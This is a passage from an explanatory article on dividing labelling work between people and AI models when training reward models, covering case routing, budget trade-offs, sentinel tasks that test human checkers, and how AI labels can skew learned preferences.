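The log-odds are zero when the system considers both answers equally likely, so the first term favours uncertain cases. The second term favours whoever is most reliable on that case, and η sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose an AI model has a noise score of 0.05 on spelling and 0.40 on humour, while a person scores 0.15 on both. If the cases are equally uncertain, the system sends spelling to the model and humour to the person.

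This formula ignores the resources each answer requires, although a person's answer takes time and a model's requires very little. Other methods divide a label's expected benefit by the resources it requires, but the review warns that this is not always the best plan over several steps. Suppose an annotator has ten minutes to spend on three cases. One takes six minutes and is worth 7 points, and the other two take five minutes each and are worth 5 points each. The six-minute case offers the most points per minute, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the annotator earns 7 points instead of 10.

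*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how to divide a fixed budget between two kinds of human feedback. A person can supply the correct label or pick the better of two AI-generated ones. Picking may well be quicker, but if both labels are wrong, it only identifies the less bad one. The researchers prove that the method's estimates are optimal as the amount of data grows. This guarantee concerns statistical estimates about a population, so it doesn't show how much human time the method would save in training a chatbot.

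### The work that remains

Somebody still has to write the instructions for the labelling model. Like the prompts in Li and Tamkin's interview study, these instructions probably have gaps that their writers don't notice, and the gaps affect every label the model produces.

Getting people to check AI labels carefully is also hard. If a model is right 98% of the time, a checker who approves everything without reading is too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats a checker's accuracy as dependent on effort, and therefore on how the developer pays. It proposes sentinel tasks, in which the AI assistant deliberately gives a wrong label. A checker who catches only half of such errors has about a 0.1% chance of catching ten in a row, while one who catches 95% has about a 60% chance. Sentinels help reveal careless checking, but each one takes up a person's time without producing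 a new label.

Even careful checking doesn't help much if it covers only a few cases and the labelling model's choices differ from people's. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, while the model always chooses the long one. If the model supplies 90% of the labels and people supply the rest, the long answer wins 94% of comparisons, although only 40% of people prefer it. More AI labels would make the reward model predict the wrong preference with greater confidence.

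The model's labels also don't show that people disagree. A sample of human answers would show a 60–40 split, and a developer could then let users choose. For personalisation, AI labels are most useful as a starting point. A developer can use them to train a kitchen robot to avoid spills, which nearly everyone dislikes, and keep the owner's answers for questions such as how fast the robot should move.
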